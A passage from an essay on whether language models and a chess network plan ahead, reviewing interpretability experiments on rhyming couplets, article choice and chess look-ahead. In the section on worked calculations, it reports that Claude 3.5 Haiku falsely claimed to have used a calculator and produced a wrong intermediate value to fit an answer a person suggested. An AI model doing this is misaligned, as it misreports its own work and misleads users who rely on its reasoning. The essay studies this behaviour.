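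Hanna and Ameisen's remaining measurement is less clear. When they gave the models the middle written under steering, but no longer steered them, the models returned to the original rhyme almost 60% of the time, compared with almost 100% from the original middle. The gap could mean that the steered words had begun to favour the new rhyme, but the figure for the original middle was bound to be high because the couplets had been selected for successful rhymes. On most of these measures, the results for the 8-billion and 14-billion models shifted slightly in the direction expected from backward planning.

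Any preparation seems to come late in the line. In a minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features in the larger models for a specific coming word, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they boosted such features while the models continued 100 children's stories, the larger models occasionally wrote a whole suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream", but the result depended heavily on how strongly the features were boosted. Maar and colleagues found something similar in Gemma2 9B. Two of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, attend to the end of the first line throughout the second. In the four couplets the team analysed, these heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering on the model's choice between the old and new wording, but they usually made a significant contribution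 only toward the end of the line.

### Where the rhyme is kept

In Haiku, the planning site was the line break. Ma and Rui looked for planning at the same position in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, their probe predicted the rhyme word better at the line break than at the first token of the second line, even though that token is closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. The rhyme word came eight tokens after the line break on average, a distance at which the same kind of probe had been useless in ordinary text.

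To see whether the models used this information, they also patched between first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line with "fear". Patching all layers at once redirected second lines to the other rhyme at these rates, from 100 second lines per figure:

| Model | Patch at the first line's last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
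| Qwen3-32B | 76% redirected | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only one of the 14 models to use the information stored at the line break. Probes could read this information in the other large models too, but replacing it had almost no effect. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B, the last word mattered in the early layers and stopped mattering around layer 30, just as the line break began to matter. The effect at the line break peaked at 63%, with a wide 95% interval (48% to 78%) because the experiment used only five pairs of lines. Steering experiments with far more data showed the same pattern. Maar and colleagues had also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in just two models, Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B.

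Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Three of them, when active at the line break, attend almost entirely to the last word of the line. Patching the heads one at a time had no effect, but patching all five together, so that they passed on only what came from the last word, redirected 57% of the rhymes. This was about nine-tenths of the effect of replacing everything at that layer.

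These figures do not measure whether a model plans. The researchers counted only the last word of the second line and did not test whether the words before it led there. Where a model stores the rhyme also doesn't show when it starts using it. A model that keeps the rhyme at the last word of the first line might still use it from the start of the second, and one that moves it to the line break might not use it until the end.

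The line break matters even less in small models. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) used features to redirect rhymes in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. He uses "prolepsis" to mean that a network commits early to an answer and no later layer reverses it. One prompt ended with the lines "She wandered in the dark about" and "And found a hidden passage", leaving the model to supply the rhyme. He suppressed the features for words ending like "about" and injected one for "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" stayed at about five in a hundred million until he intervened at the final token of the prompt, where it rose to 0.457.

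In the first version of the paper, Jacopin presented this as a replication of the planning site in Haiku. In July 2026 he published a correction. The effective token was the last one before the rhyme word, not the line break. Later experiments, including one in which the models composed the whole line, showed that the line break had no causal effect in either model, though he has not yet reported them in full. His corrected main result is what we would expect from improvisation, since raising the probability of a word just before it is due requires no plan.

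His finding may not contradict the claim that planning begins at one billion parameters. Jacopin also tried steering vectors of the kind Maar and colleagues used, and they failed completely. But he applied them at the final token of the prompt, whereas Maar and colleagues had most success at the last word of the first line. A small model can represent the rhyme at one of these positions and nothing useful at the other. It also matters that these models are poor at writing poetry. Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when given only a single line, but rhymed 78% of the time when Jacopin first showed it a finished couplet.

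The open-model studies largely agree on where models represent the rhyme. In nearly all of them it is at the last word of the first line, and in two of the larger Gemma models it is also at the line break. The studies disagree about whether the middle of the second line is written to lead up to the rhyme, mostly because their tests differ in difficulty.

### A remembered sound or a coming word

A model needs some record of "fright" to rhyme with it. The objection is that these experiments found that record and mistook it for a plan. If so, patching the last word of the first line is like replacing "fright" with "fear" on the page. Any competent writer would then rhyme with "fear", whether or not she plans her lines. The patched activations would reflect a word already written and need not represent a future one.

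This is a serious objection to most of the evidence from open models. In Maar and colleagues' experiments, steering at the last word typically worked in the lower layers, where one would expect a network to still be identifying the word it has just read. The sound features that Hanna and Ameisen changed in Qwen3 were a record in this sense, because the model looked them up shortly before it needed them. Even the five heads in Gemma-3-27B copy something from the last word to the line break, and Ma and Rui's patch can't show whether they copy a sound or a choice.

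*I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025), which studies Llama 3.2, proposes that models learn a structured model of pronunciation from text alone, without hearing anything. It builds on evidence that models learn facts about the world in the same way. It also points out that Lindsey and colleagues did not rigorously study the representations of sound on which Haiku's rhyming depends.

A better reply is to change the word while keeping the sound fixed. "Rabbit" and "habit" rhyme equally well with "grab it", so a representation of the sound alone can't explain the choice between them. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Haiku changed the ending to "habit" and rewrote the middle of the line to match. The exchange of "fight" for "light" is the same kind of test, since "night" rhymes with both. In Haiku, the researchers also found the two kinds of representation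 in different places, the sounds at "it" and the words at the line break.

The injections support the same conclusion. Neither "green" nor "rabbit" rhymes with "light", so Haiku could still have used the old sound, but it wrote toward the new word instead. The injections are weaker evidence than the suppressions, because a strong enough intervention can make a network do things it would never do on its own. Together, though, they answer the objection for Haiku, at least in poems where the researchers found word features.

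These results don't answer the objection that the line break carries only a sound for the open models. Gemma-3-27B is the most promising one to test. An experiment could take two first lines that both end in "night", one that leads the model to end its couplet in "fight" and one that leads it to "light", and swap their activations at the line break. If the endings swap too, the line break carries more than a sound. The swap also carries over what the first lines are about, and a line about soldiers may produce "fight" for that reason alone, so the experiment needs a control. A pair of lines on different subjects that lead to the same rhyme word would show how much the subject contributes. If the endings stay the same, or follow the subject rather than the word, the objection is right about Gemma too.

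A remembered sound could count as a goal in a weaker sense. Someone who knows that her line must rhyme with "stayed" has something to aim at before she has chosen a word. But a language model retains information about every earlier word, and most of those words are not goals. One could test whether the sound constrains what comes next by putting the same first line in a couplet and in a prose passage, then comparing the activations at the line break. If the sound is prominent only when a rhyme is due, the model is preparing for the rhyme, whereas equal prominence in both would mean it is only storing the sound. Ma and Rui's comparison with ordinary text is a step toward this test, but it used different sentences, so it can't separate the effect of the coming rhyme from that of the words themselves.

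### Expecting an ending and writing to suit it

If Haiku does represent "rabbit" at the line break, it may represent it as Anscombe's detective represents butter, as something it expects to see. Haiku learned to write by predicting text, much of it by people who set up their rhymes. Poets who are going to end a line in "rabbit" are more likely to write "like a starving" before it. A model that expects "rabbit" should therefore give more probability to "like", and a model whose expectation has been suppressed should give it less. By the chain rule of probability, such a model can write the same lines as one that chooses its ending first. So forecasting alone, without a goal, could explain the change from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit".

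The same argument applies to the test in which Maar and colleagues discarded the first line. The earlier words in a human poet's line hint at its ending, so those in a good imitation will too. The model's success shows only that it has learned what such lines are like.

The way these models learn strengthens the objection. In ordinary training, a model predicts the next word of a text and then receives the word the author wrote, whatever it predicted. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this reduces the pressure to plan, because a model that fails to prepare for a later word still receives the author's words, which do prepare for it. The model never has to finish a line that it began badly. This training therefore rewards a model for predicting how a line will end, but not for steering the line toward that ending.

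One can answer that Haiku is forecasting its own poem, so the forecast helps decide what the line will be, as the "green" injections show. Nothing in "The silver moon casts its gentle light" suggests that the next line will end in "green", and the rhyme counts against it. A detective with "green" on the list should have corrected the list to fit this evidence. Haiku instead wrote a meadow into the line so that it could end in "green". By the test of direction of fit, this representation behaved more like the shopper's list, since the text changed to match it.

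This reply is only partly successful. A network of this kind computes its activations at the line break once and never revises them, so Haiku could not have corrected its "list" there. It could have given the injected word less weight later, as the more ordinary evidence came in, and in 30% of cases the line did end differently. An expectation can also make itself come true without being a goal, as the nervous speaker's did.

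Bratman's questions about finding means and correcting course require more than this. Hanna and Ameisen came closest to testing them when they gave Qwen3 models the middle of a line written for a different rhyme. The models returned to the original rhyme almost 60% of the time. This looks like correction, but a forecaster that has learned that couplets rhyme would also expect a rhyme after an awkward middle, so the result doesn't show whether the models were planning or only predicting.

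The way chat models are trained offers some support for the reply. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further, which can include scoring text it has written itself, and a badly prepared rhyme can lower that score. Hanna and Ameisen expect such training to increase the pressure to plan. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, generally showed more planning than the same models without that training. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the instruction-tuned models also rhyme better, all of Maar and colleagues' measures rise and fall together, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training a model on its own writing.

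Forcing a word on Haiku in mid-line would not settle whether it forecasts "rabbit" or plans toward it. After "His hunger was a powerful", a forecaster should lower its expectation of "rabbit" and finish with "habit", while a writer set on "rabbit" should find another way to reach it. But a sensible poet would also switch to "habit", because her goal was a couplet that rhymes and makes sense, and "rabbit" was only one way to achieve it. The test therefore has to concern the rhyme, not the particular word.

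A rhyming couplet can help test whether a model plans toward a rhyme or only predicts one. An experimenter could force an awkward middle into the second line, one after which even good poets often fail to rhyme. The model would see the unfinished line once as a stranger's work, and be asked how it probably ended, and once as its own work, to continue. If it rhymes no more often in its own line than it predicts for the stranger's, prediction alone can explain its behavior. If it rhymes much more often in its own line, for example by adding a clause so that the last word makes sense, it is changing its plan to keep pursuing its goal, as Bratman's Terror Bomber does when he learns that the school has moved.

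A forecast meets the definition of a goal representation if the system works to fulfil it and finds new means when the old ones fail. On a view like Velleman's, an intention is a forecast of this kind. A critic who said that the model is only forecasting a careful poet, in this case itself, would therefore be right, but this would not show that the model lacks a goal.

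## Earlier steps fitted to a later word or answer

A line of verse has several words before its rhyme, so researchers can disagree about how many of them prepare for it. The choice between "a" and "an" is a simpler case because only one word could prepare for the noun. "Someone who handles financial records is" can continue with "an accountant" or "a bookkeeper", so the article has to match a noun that hasn't been written yet. A model that writes "an" because it is about to write "accountant" has selected a means to an end, though a very small one.

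Many words that come before a planned word aren't chosen to lead to it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. If both are true, the model is planning forward. But "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so the model didn't choose it to lead to "Austin".

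### "An" for the sake of "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) on 458 descriptions of professions and concrete objects. Of the nouns, 353 take "a" and 105 take "an", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. For this reason, they scored the two articles separately. All five models wrote "a" for more than 80% of the nouns that need it. The two smallest models never wrote "an", the next two wrote it for some of the nouns that need it, and only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote it for more than 80% of them.

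The small models might not have known the nouns. To check, the researchers supplied the right article and let each model continue. The models then generally produced the intended noun more than 60% of the time, and the larger ones more than 80%.

A second task more clearly separates knowing the answer from preparing for it. The model has to continue a text such as "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there", which needs "is" if one animal is left and "are" otherwise. When the researchers supplied the right verb, every model gave the right number every time. When the models had to choose the verb, the two smallest failed to write "is", the 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than chance, and the larger ones were always right. The small models could do the subtraction, but they didn't use the result in time to choose the verb.

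To see how the successful models chose the article, Hanna and Ameisen traced features at the last word of the prompt. In the accountant example, that word was "is", and the 14-billion model already had active features for "accountant" there. These fed other features that promote the same word, which in turn fed features that promote "an". Where a model had chosen the right article, the researchers set the noun features to zero, and the probability of "an" fell. Where it had chosen the wrong one, they multiplied the features by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply, slightly more so in the larger models. Both changes also worked in the 4-billion and 8-billion models, although those models often failed without them. As a control, the researchers made the same changes to randomly chosen active features. Removing these occasionally reduced performance, but boosting them did not help.

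The smaller models seem to fail at different points. The two smallest seldom had any noun features active. The middle two had far fewer active when they wrongly wrote "a" than when they correctly wrote "an", which suggests that they failed to represent the noun early enough. The 14-billion-parameter model had many active whether it succeeded or failed, so its remaining errors probably arise in using the noun to choose the article.

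### Why "a" hardly moved

For nouns that take "a", neither change had much effect. Hanna and Ameisen's explanation is that "a" is the more common article, so the noun features matter mainly when a model has to depart from its usual prediction.

As an example with invented numbers, let d be the network's score for "an" minus its score for "a". If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "an" is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ). Suppose d is −2 without any information about the noun, and each noun's features move d by 3 points toward the correct article.

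| Planned noun | d with the noun features | Probability of the right article | d without them | Probability of the right article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accountant | −2 + 3 = 1 | 0.73 | −2 | 0.12 |
| teacher | −2 − 3 = −5 | 0.99 | −2 | 0.88 |

The features contribute equally in both rows. Removing them takes the model from probably right to almost certainly wrong about "an accountant", but hardly affects "a teacher". Boosting them also affects "an accountant" more. If the features for "accountant" contributed only 1 point, the model would write "an" with probability 0.27, and multiplying them by five would raise that to 0.95. The probability of "a" before "teacher" is already so high that boosting could barely raise it.

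The lack of change therefore leaves open whether the model writes "a" to fit "teacher" or because it usually writes "a". The evidence of means-selection comes from "an", where the usual choice would be wrong.

### Two objections

The features for "accountant" must influence the choice between "a" and "an" mostly through later features that promote a particular article. Alternatively, they could directly raise the scores of both "an" and "accountant", while another part of the network recognised that an article was due and raised both "a" and "an". The extra push would then decide between the articles without the model selecting anything. Hanna and Ameisen tested this alternative by repeating their changes while holding the model's other features at their original values, so that the noun features could act only directly on the output. Removing the noun features then did less harm, and boosting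 them made the result worse as often as better.

They also boosted the noun features while the models continued children's stories. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it, so the features do not produce the article on their own. A fixed push toward "an" whenever accountants came up would be more like the pigeon's peck than a choice of means, because it would occur whether or not an article was due.

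The other objection is that a model may treat "an accountant" as a single word made of several tokens, so that writing "an" is no more of a plan than writing the first syllable of "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models behave similarly with "there is 1 dog left", where "is" and "1 dog" are unlikely to form a single unit. Boosting or removing the features for the number changed the choice of "is", though not of "are", which is again the more common form. The reply is a good one because the model has to compute the 1 by subtraction and can't have stored it with the verb. But in both tasks the fitted word comes directly before the word it is fitted to, so the results are evidence of selection only one step ahead.

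The pattern carries over unevenly to other languages. In Spanish, where the model must choose "el" or "la" to match the gender of the coming noun, no Qwen3 model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right. Few noun features were active, and changing them did little. The Qwen3 models know Chinese much better than Spanish. Chinese puts measure words between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the noun features of one Chinese sentence with those of another, the measure word changed to match in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and up to 52% in larger ones. They used only ten sentences, and some of the effect may have been direct, because certain measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

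Changing the noun shows that the article depends on the goal, which is only one of the psychologists' two criteria for goal-directed action. To test the other, whether the article also depends on its link to the goal, an experimenter could keep "accountant" as the planned noun but require an adjective before it, such as "certified". The correct article would then be "a". A model that had only tied "accountant" to "an" would get this wrong, while a model that took the adjective into account would switch to "a" and still plan the same noun.

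### Steering toward a different answer

Maar and colleagues looked for the same dependence in question answering, using their 23 open models. They built ten noun pairs, each with one noun that takes "an" and one that takes "a", such as "elephant" and "whale", and ran each pair in both directions, for 20 in total. For each noun, they wrote 13 questions to compute a steering vector and 5 more to test it. For each pair, they wrote seven neutral questions that either noun could plausibly answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

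They added the vector at a single token near the end of the question, before the model had written any of its answer. For example, when they steered a question about elephants toward "whale", models became more likely to answer "whale", and wrote "a" more often and "an" less often. The choice of article shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models, including those with only a billion parameters.

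Steering produced the new noun much less often than a direct question about it would have. Maar and colleagues suggest that the model's plan for its answer is spread over several tokens and layers, so a change in one place captures only part of it. The method is also ambiguous, because an elephant–whale vector may carry information about the article as well as the animal. Every question on one side of the vector has an answer that takes "an", and every question on the other has one that takes "a". The model might choose the article directly from the vector, then choose a noun that goes with it.

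A smaller experiment addresses this worry, though for verbs. Maar and colleagues asked Gemma3 27B questions such as how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, with an answer that began "Now there". For that question, steering at the question mark toward the answer "1" made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. If the vector had carried only the verb, the model would have had to get the "1" from having just written "is". But when the researchers added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1". So in this example the vector seems to have carried the number, which then influenced the verb. This example is favourable, however. Over the whole test, steering changed the number in 9% of cases in one direction and none in the other.

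### An answer worked backward

In the examples so far, the model chooses from a small number of forms of a word, and one of them is often its usual choice anyway. Lindsey and colleagues describe a case with many more possible steps. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that wrote the "rabbit" couplet, calculations to do in writing, and traced how it arrived at an intermediate number.

One problem required the square root of 0.64. Haiku's features showed it taking the square root of 64, which is 8, and it wrote the correct value. Another required the cosine of 23423, which Haiku can't work out directly. Haiku gave a number and wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation and call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning that Haiku answered without regard for whether the answer was true. They add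 that their method could have missed something, such as a guess based on which values cosines most often take.

They then gave Haiku a problem with the same cosine, in which it had to multiply the result by 5, and told it that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku now gave the cosine as 0.8. The features indicate how it got there:

1. Features for "4" were active because of the suggested answer.
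2. Features for "5" were active because of the problem and Haiku's own words about multiplying by 5.
3. Together these activated features for dividing by 5, and then for the fact that 4 / 5 is 0.8.
4. These activated features that made Haiku write the "8" in "0.8".

Haiku could then multiply 0.8 by 5 to get the suggested answer, 4. The cosine of 23423 is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians and 0.921 if it is in degrees, so 0.8 is wrong either way and is just the value needed to reach 4.

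When Lindsey and colleagues checked this by suppressing the group of features for "4", "5" or division by 5, Haiku's response moved away from 0.8. They also varied the suggested answer. With the cosine, Haiku consistently wrote steps that led to the suggested answer. With the square root, it sometimes second-guessed itself but always computed 8 and ended with the correct answer. The suggestion therefore did not determine the steps when Haiku could do the calculation itself.

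This is a clearer instance of means-selection than the article before "accountant". The intermediate number changed both when the suggested answer changed and when the researchers suppressed the "5" that links the two. A model can learn from text that "an" goes before "accountant", but there is no such connection between the cosine of 23423 and 0.8, so Haiku had to work out the number from the suggested answer and the upcoming multiplication. Suppressing the "5" only disrupts the link, though. A stronger test would change the problem so that Haiku had to multiply by 8, and check whether it then gave the cosine as 0.5.

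The evidence for this clearer case is also much thinner than that from the experiments on articles, which cover hundreds of nouns and several models, with controls. The clearer case rests on a few prompts, which Lindsey and colleagues describe as somewhat artificial, and they had a good idea beforehand of what they would find. They also couldn't explain why Haiku used the suggestion, because their method doesn't trace what causes a model to attend to one earlier word and not another.

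A model can also work backward from an answer without aiming at it. If Haiku took the person's word that the answer was 4, it could reasonably conclude that the cosine must be 0.8, just as someone who knows that five equally priced tickets cost 4 pounds in total can conclude that each cost 80 pence. On this reading, the 4 is evidence, as it would be for Anscombe's detective. The division is the same whether Haiku was inferring from the 4 or aiming at it, so we can't tell from the features which it was doing. Haiku's response counts somewhat against the inference reading, since it presented 0.8 as a step toward the answer and not as an inference from it. But a careless writer who believed the person might do the same.

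A suggested answer of 7 would help separate the two, because it implies a cosine of 1.4 and no cosine is greater than 1. If Haiku were treating the suggestion as evidence, it should now doubt it, but if it were trying to reach the suggested answer, it should look for another way to get to 7, perhaps by making a mistake in a later step. The "4" in the original problem can be a goal representation only if Haiku adjusts its steps to reach it even when there is good reason to think it wrong.

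### When the first step goes wrong

A model that represents its goal can still take a step that doesn't serve it. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) argue that models tend to start badly and then correct themselves. They showed two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, 64 numbers drawn at random around an undisclosed mean and asked for more numbers from the same source. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 across a hundred runs. When the true mean was 0, its first number averaged −9.6. Later numbers moved toward the true mean, sometimes overshot it, and then settled close to it.

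Their explanation treats planning as a form of Bayesian inference, in which a model weighs a possible continuation s, given a prompt I, by

P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) P(s).

The first term on the right measures how well the continuation accounts for the prompt, and the second measures how likely the continuation is in general. Yan and colleagues propose that text written by people, or numbers from outside, is slightly unfamiliar to a model and makes it uncertain, so the second term dominates at first. As the model's own output fills the context, the prompt counts for more and the bias fades.

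To test this, they gave each model 64 of its own numbers to continue from. Llama's first number was then significantly closer to the true mean when that mean was 50, 10 or 0, but further from it when the mean was 30 or −30. Qwen showed no significant difference between the two conditions at any of the seven means. These results support the claim that first outputs are often off, but give only mixed support to the explanation.

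In another experiment, Yan and colleagues had the models write sequences of 60 guesses at people's heights. The activations at a given token predicted a guess eight tokens later more accurately as the sequence went on, with the share of variance explained rising to nearly 0.8 for Llama and almost 1 for Qwen. They interpret this as a plan becoming steadier. But with only 69 sequences for each model and thousands of activations to predict from, a good fit is easy to get. The models also always chose the most likely token, so the sequences may have become more repetitive and therefore easier to predict. Yan and colleagues say they have not tested free text.

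A random number is also not a means to the numbers after it. If the first number is too low, the next one can still be right, so these false starts are errors of accuracy and not failures to choose a suitable step. The Qwen3 models that wrote "are" when one animal was left did fail to choose a suitable step, because the right number could not grammatically follow that verb. They could not go back and change the verb, and the smaller ones went on to write "there are 1 dog".

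Hanna and Ameisen also supplied the wrong verb themselves to see what the models would write next. The smaller models still gave the right number, even though this made the sentence ungrammatical. The 14-billion and 32-billion models, which were the best at choosing the verb to suit the number, often changed the number to suit the verb instead. If "is" was already there, they tended to write "1" even when more animals were left. A writer set on giving the right number could have kept the verb by writing "there is a group of 4 dogs".

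## Future moves inside a chess network

A chess player may let her opponent take a knight so that she can give checkmate on her next turn. Giving up the knight is a good move only because the checkmate follows. Moves like this are better than rhymes or articles for studying means-selection because there is no other reason to choose them. Researchers also know which line of play is right, and they know what looking ahead involves because conventional chess programs do it explicitly, by trying out moves and replies.

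### A chess engine without its search

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. It combines this network with a search that plays through possible continuations from the current position. The network helps determine which moves the search tries first and estimates how good the resulting positions are. Because the search looks ahead by design, researchers have to remove it to test whether the network itself looks ahead.

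The part studied is the policy network, which takes in a position and gives a probability for every legal move. It has about 100 million parameters in 15 layers and works much like a language model, except that its tokens are the 64 squares of the board. Each square has its own activations, which can draw on those of every other square. The network scores a move using only the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. A bot that used a slightly smaller version of this network, with no search, earned ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

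Leela's developers trained its policy network to predict how often the search would visit each move, so the network learned to imitate the results of looking ahead. That doesn't mean the network looks ahead itself, since a student can memorise the solutions in a book of chess problems without calculating them.

### The knight on g6 and the rook on h4

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a listed best line of play for both sides. Each player's turn counts as a move, so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

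The puzzles were meant to be positions where rules of thumb would fail. A puzzle qualified only if Leela gave each of the player's moves a probability of at least 50% and a much smaller network gave none of them more than 10%. The smaller network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was close to forced. This left 22,500 puzzles. Because of this selection, the results show what Leela can do in difficult positions, but not how often it does so in an ordinary game.

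In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. This pulls the pawn off the h-file, and White checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4.

To find out where Leela stores the information it needs, Jenner and colleagues made a slightly different board for each puzzle by adding or removing a pawn or moving a piece. They picked changes that made Leela stop choosing the winning move but hardly affected the smaller network. In the knight puzzle, the change was on h6. They then ran Leela on the original board and patched in activations from the changed board, one square and one layer at a time.

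In the early layers, the important square was h6, because the two boards differ only there. In the middle layers it was h4, where the rook will move on White's next turn. In the late layers it was g6, because the network computes the score of the knight's move partly from that square.

The same pattern appeared across the whole set of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured the effect as a drop in the log-odds of the right move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that Leela gives it. At layer 10, replacing the activations on the third move's landing square lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Replacing those on the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log-odds by only 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%.

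If Leela uses what it stores on h4 to choose the knight's move, something has to carry that information from h4 to g6. Attention heads move information between squares. Each of Leela's 360 heads has 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares, which set how much one square draws on another. When the team patched the heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 had by far the largest effect. They then zeroed the one weight in this head that sets how much the first move's landing square draws on the third move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

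Leela also has heads whose weights follow how a particular piece moves. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the knight puzzle, the rook heads could help to work out what a rook on h4 would attack. To test this kind of role, Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the piece making the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of the square where it would land, except back to the square the piece came from. They used puzzles that continued past the third move, so that the move still had consequences to work out. In 60% of these puzzles, the log-odds of Leela's top move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other kinds of piece had little effect. Recalling a memorised answer would not require a rook's lines of attack from a square where no rook yet stands, so this is some of the best evidence that the network computes its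 answer.

Finally, they trained a probe to read off the third move itself. It looks for the third move's landing square, given that the first move lands on t₁:

P(third move lands on y | t₁) = softmax over y of ( h(y)ᵀ Uᵀ V h(t₁) + c ).

Here h(y) is the list of activations on square y, while U, V and c are learned. The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. A second probe of the same form finds the square that the piece leaves. After layer 12, the probe was 92% accurate, against 15% for the same probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights. The probe's accuracy therefore depended on what Leela had learned.

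The 92% figure applies to puzzles that Leela solves and in which the line is nearly forced. But the results as a whole would be hard to explain as future encoding alone. Information about the rook's move is present at a particular place, a particular head carries it to the square of the knight's move, and cutting that connection makes the knight's move less likely.

The changed boards also test means-selection without looking inside the network. A small change on h6 ruins the combination, and Leela stops favouring the knight's move. The researchers picked changes that had this effect, so these boards can't show how reliably Leela responds when a combination is ruined, though they report that they could almost always find such a change.

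### Further ahead

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to the player's fifth and seventh moves. The seven-move puzzles came from a new set of about 2,200. The probe's accuracy fell for later moves, and for the seventh it was only slightly better than on a random network. Patching had a clear effect for the fifth move in most kinds of puzzle and a small effect for the seventh. The network's look-ahead seems to reach its limit at about seven moves, four of them the player's own.

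The effect of a future move depends strongly on the kind of line. Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The third move's square had the largest effect when the opponent captured the piece the player had just moved and the player then moved to a different square, as in the knight sacrifice. It had the smallest effect when the third move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to, usually to recapture. The same ordering held for the fifth move when Cruz compared the squares of moves three, four and five. This suggests that Leela has a general way of handling a sacrifice and its follow-up, wherever they occur in the line. The pattern was looser for the seventh move, and one group of five-move puzzles did not fit it.

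Leela also seems to process checkmates separately. The head that Jenner and colleagues found is more active when the line ends in mate, while another head in the same layer is more active when it doesn't.

### Predicted replies and chosen moves

White chooses to move the knight to g6 and then the rook to h4, but can only predict that Black's pawn will take the knight in between. A line of play therefore contains entries from both of Anscombe's lists. If Black plays something else, White's prediction was wrong and White should revise it. But if White means to play the rook to h4 and puts it on g4, the mistake is in the move. A network that plays Sokoban, a single-player box-pushing puzzle, doesn't have to predict an opponent's replies.

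Leela encodes the opponent's future moves as well as the player's. Cruz found that a probe could read both with high accuracy in five-move puzzles where all the moves land on different squares. The fourth move, which is the opponent's, was harder to read than the player's fifth. Part of the probe's success with the second move may not reflect foresight, because it also did notably well on that move with a random network.

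In patching experiments, however, replacing the activations on the square of the player's next move had a large effect, while replacing those on the square of the opponent's reply had little. Cruz found no group of puzzles in which either of the opponent's moves (the second and fourth in the sequence) had a significant direct effect when it landed on a square that no other move used. Jenner and colleagues had found the same for the second move and are unsure why. They suggest that the reply may be obvious in their puzzles, or that suppressing the opponent's best response doesn't make the player's first move any worse.

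Their second suggestion matters because it means the test could miss a reply even if Leela relied on it. Suppose the activations on some square encode that Black can take the knight, and a researcher erases this information. The knight's move would then look like a safe check, and Leela might rate it even higher. Instead of looking for a drop in the log-odds of the right move, it would be better to use positions where a tempting move fails because of one strong reply. If Leela uses its prediction of that reply, removing the prediction should make the bad move more likely.

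The choice of puzzles also makes the opponent's reply hard to study. In 83% of the 22,500 puzzles, the opponent captures on the square where the player has just moved, so patching that square affects both moves. And since the researchers kept only puzzles in which a tiny network could predict the reply, Leela may not need to store much about it. The data show that the player's own next move helps determine the present one, but they don't rule out a similar role for the predicted reply.

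It's also not obvious that Leela has chosen the rook's move when it moves the knight. The policy network keeps nothing from its previous turn, so after the pawn takes the knight, it calculates its next move afresh. At the first move, the rook's move to h4 is a forecast of what the same network will do next time, much as the shopper might forecast his own shopping. Leela can make this forecast come true, which it can't do with its forecast of Black's reply. But unlike Bratman's pilot, Leela doesn't carry a plan with it and check its progress against it. A person who worked out the whole combination at every turn, and forgot it after moving, would play the same moves.

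The objection about forecasting from the discussion of Claude's couplets also applies to Leela, which learned to predict a search's choices. The look-ahead can still be real, because finding checkmates helps a network predict a player that sacrifices knights to reach them. But the objection leaves open whether winning is the network's own goal or only a pattern in the play it imitates.

### Comparing lines or recognising one

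A person solving the knight puzzle might try several moves in her head and reject all but one, or she might recognize this kind of checkmate and play it at once. Jenner and colleagues tested a single line in each puzzle and say they did not test whether Leela compares lines, which one might call search.

Cruz searched about four million puzzles and found 609 in which Leela gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves and predicted with high confidence how each line would continue. The two lines used different squares, and neither was a quick checkmate. Cruz then patched the squares of one line and measured the odds of the other. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the other line's first move more likely.

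We would expect this from a system that compares two lines, but it would also happen without any comparison inside the network. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1, so if Leela assessed each line on its own and patching made one look worse, the first move of the other would automatically become more likely. Cruz's study of the attention head from layer 12 suggests that Leela may assess the lines separately. The head carried information from the third move to the first within each line, with little exchange between the two lines.

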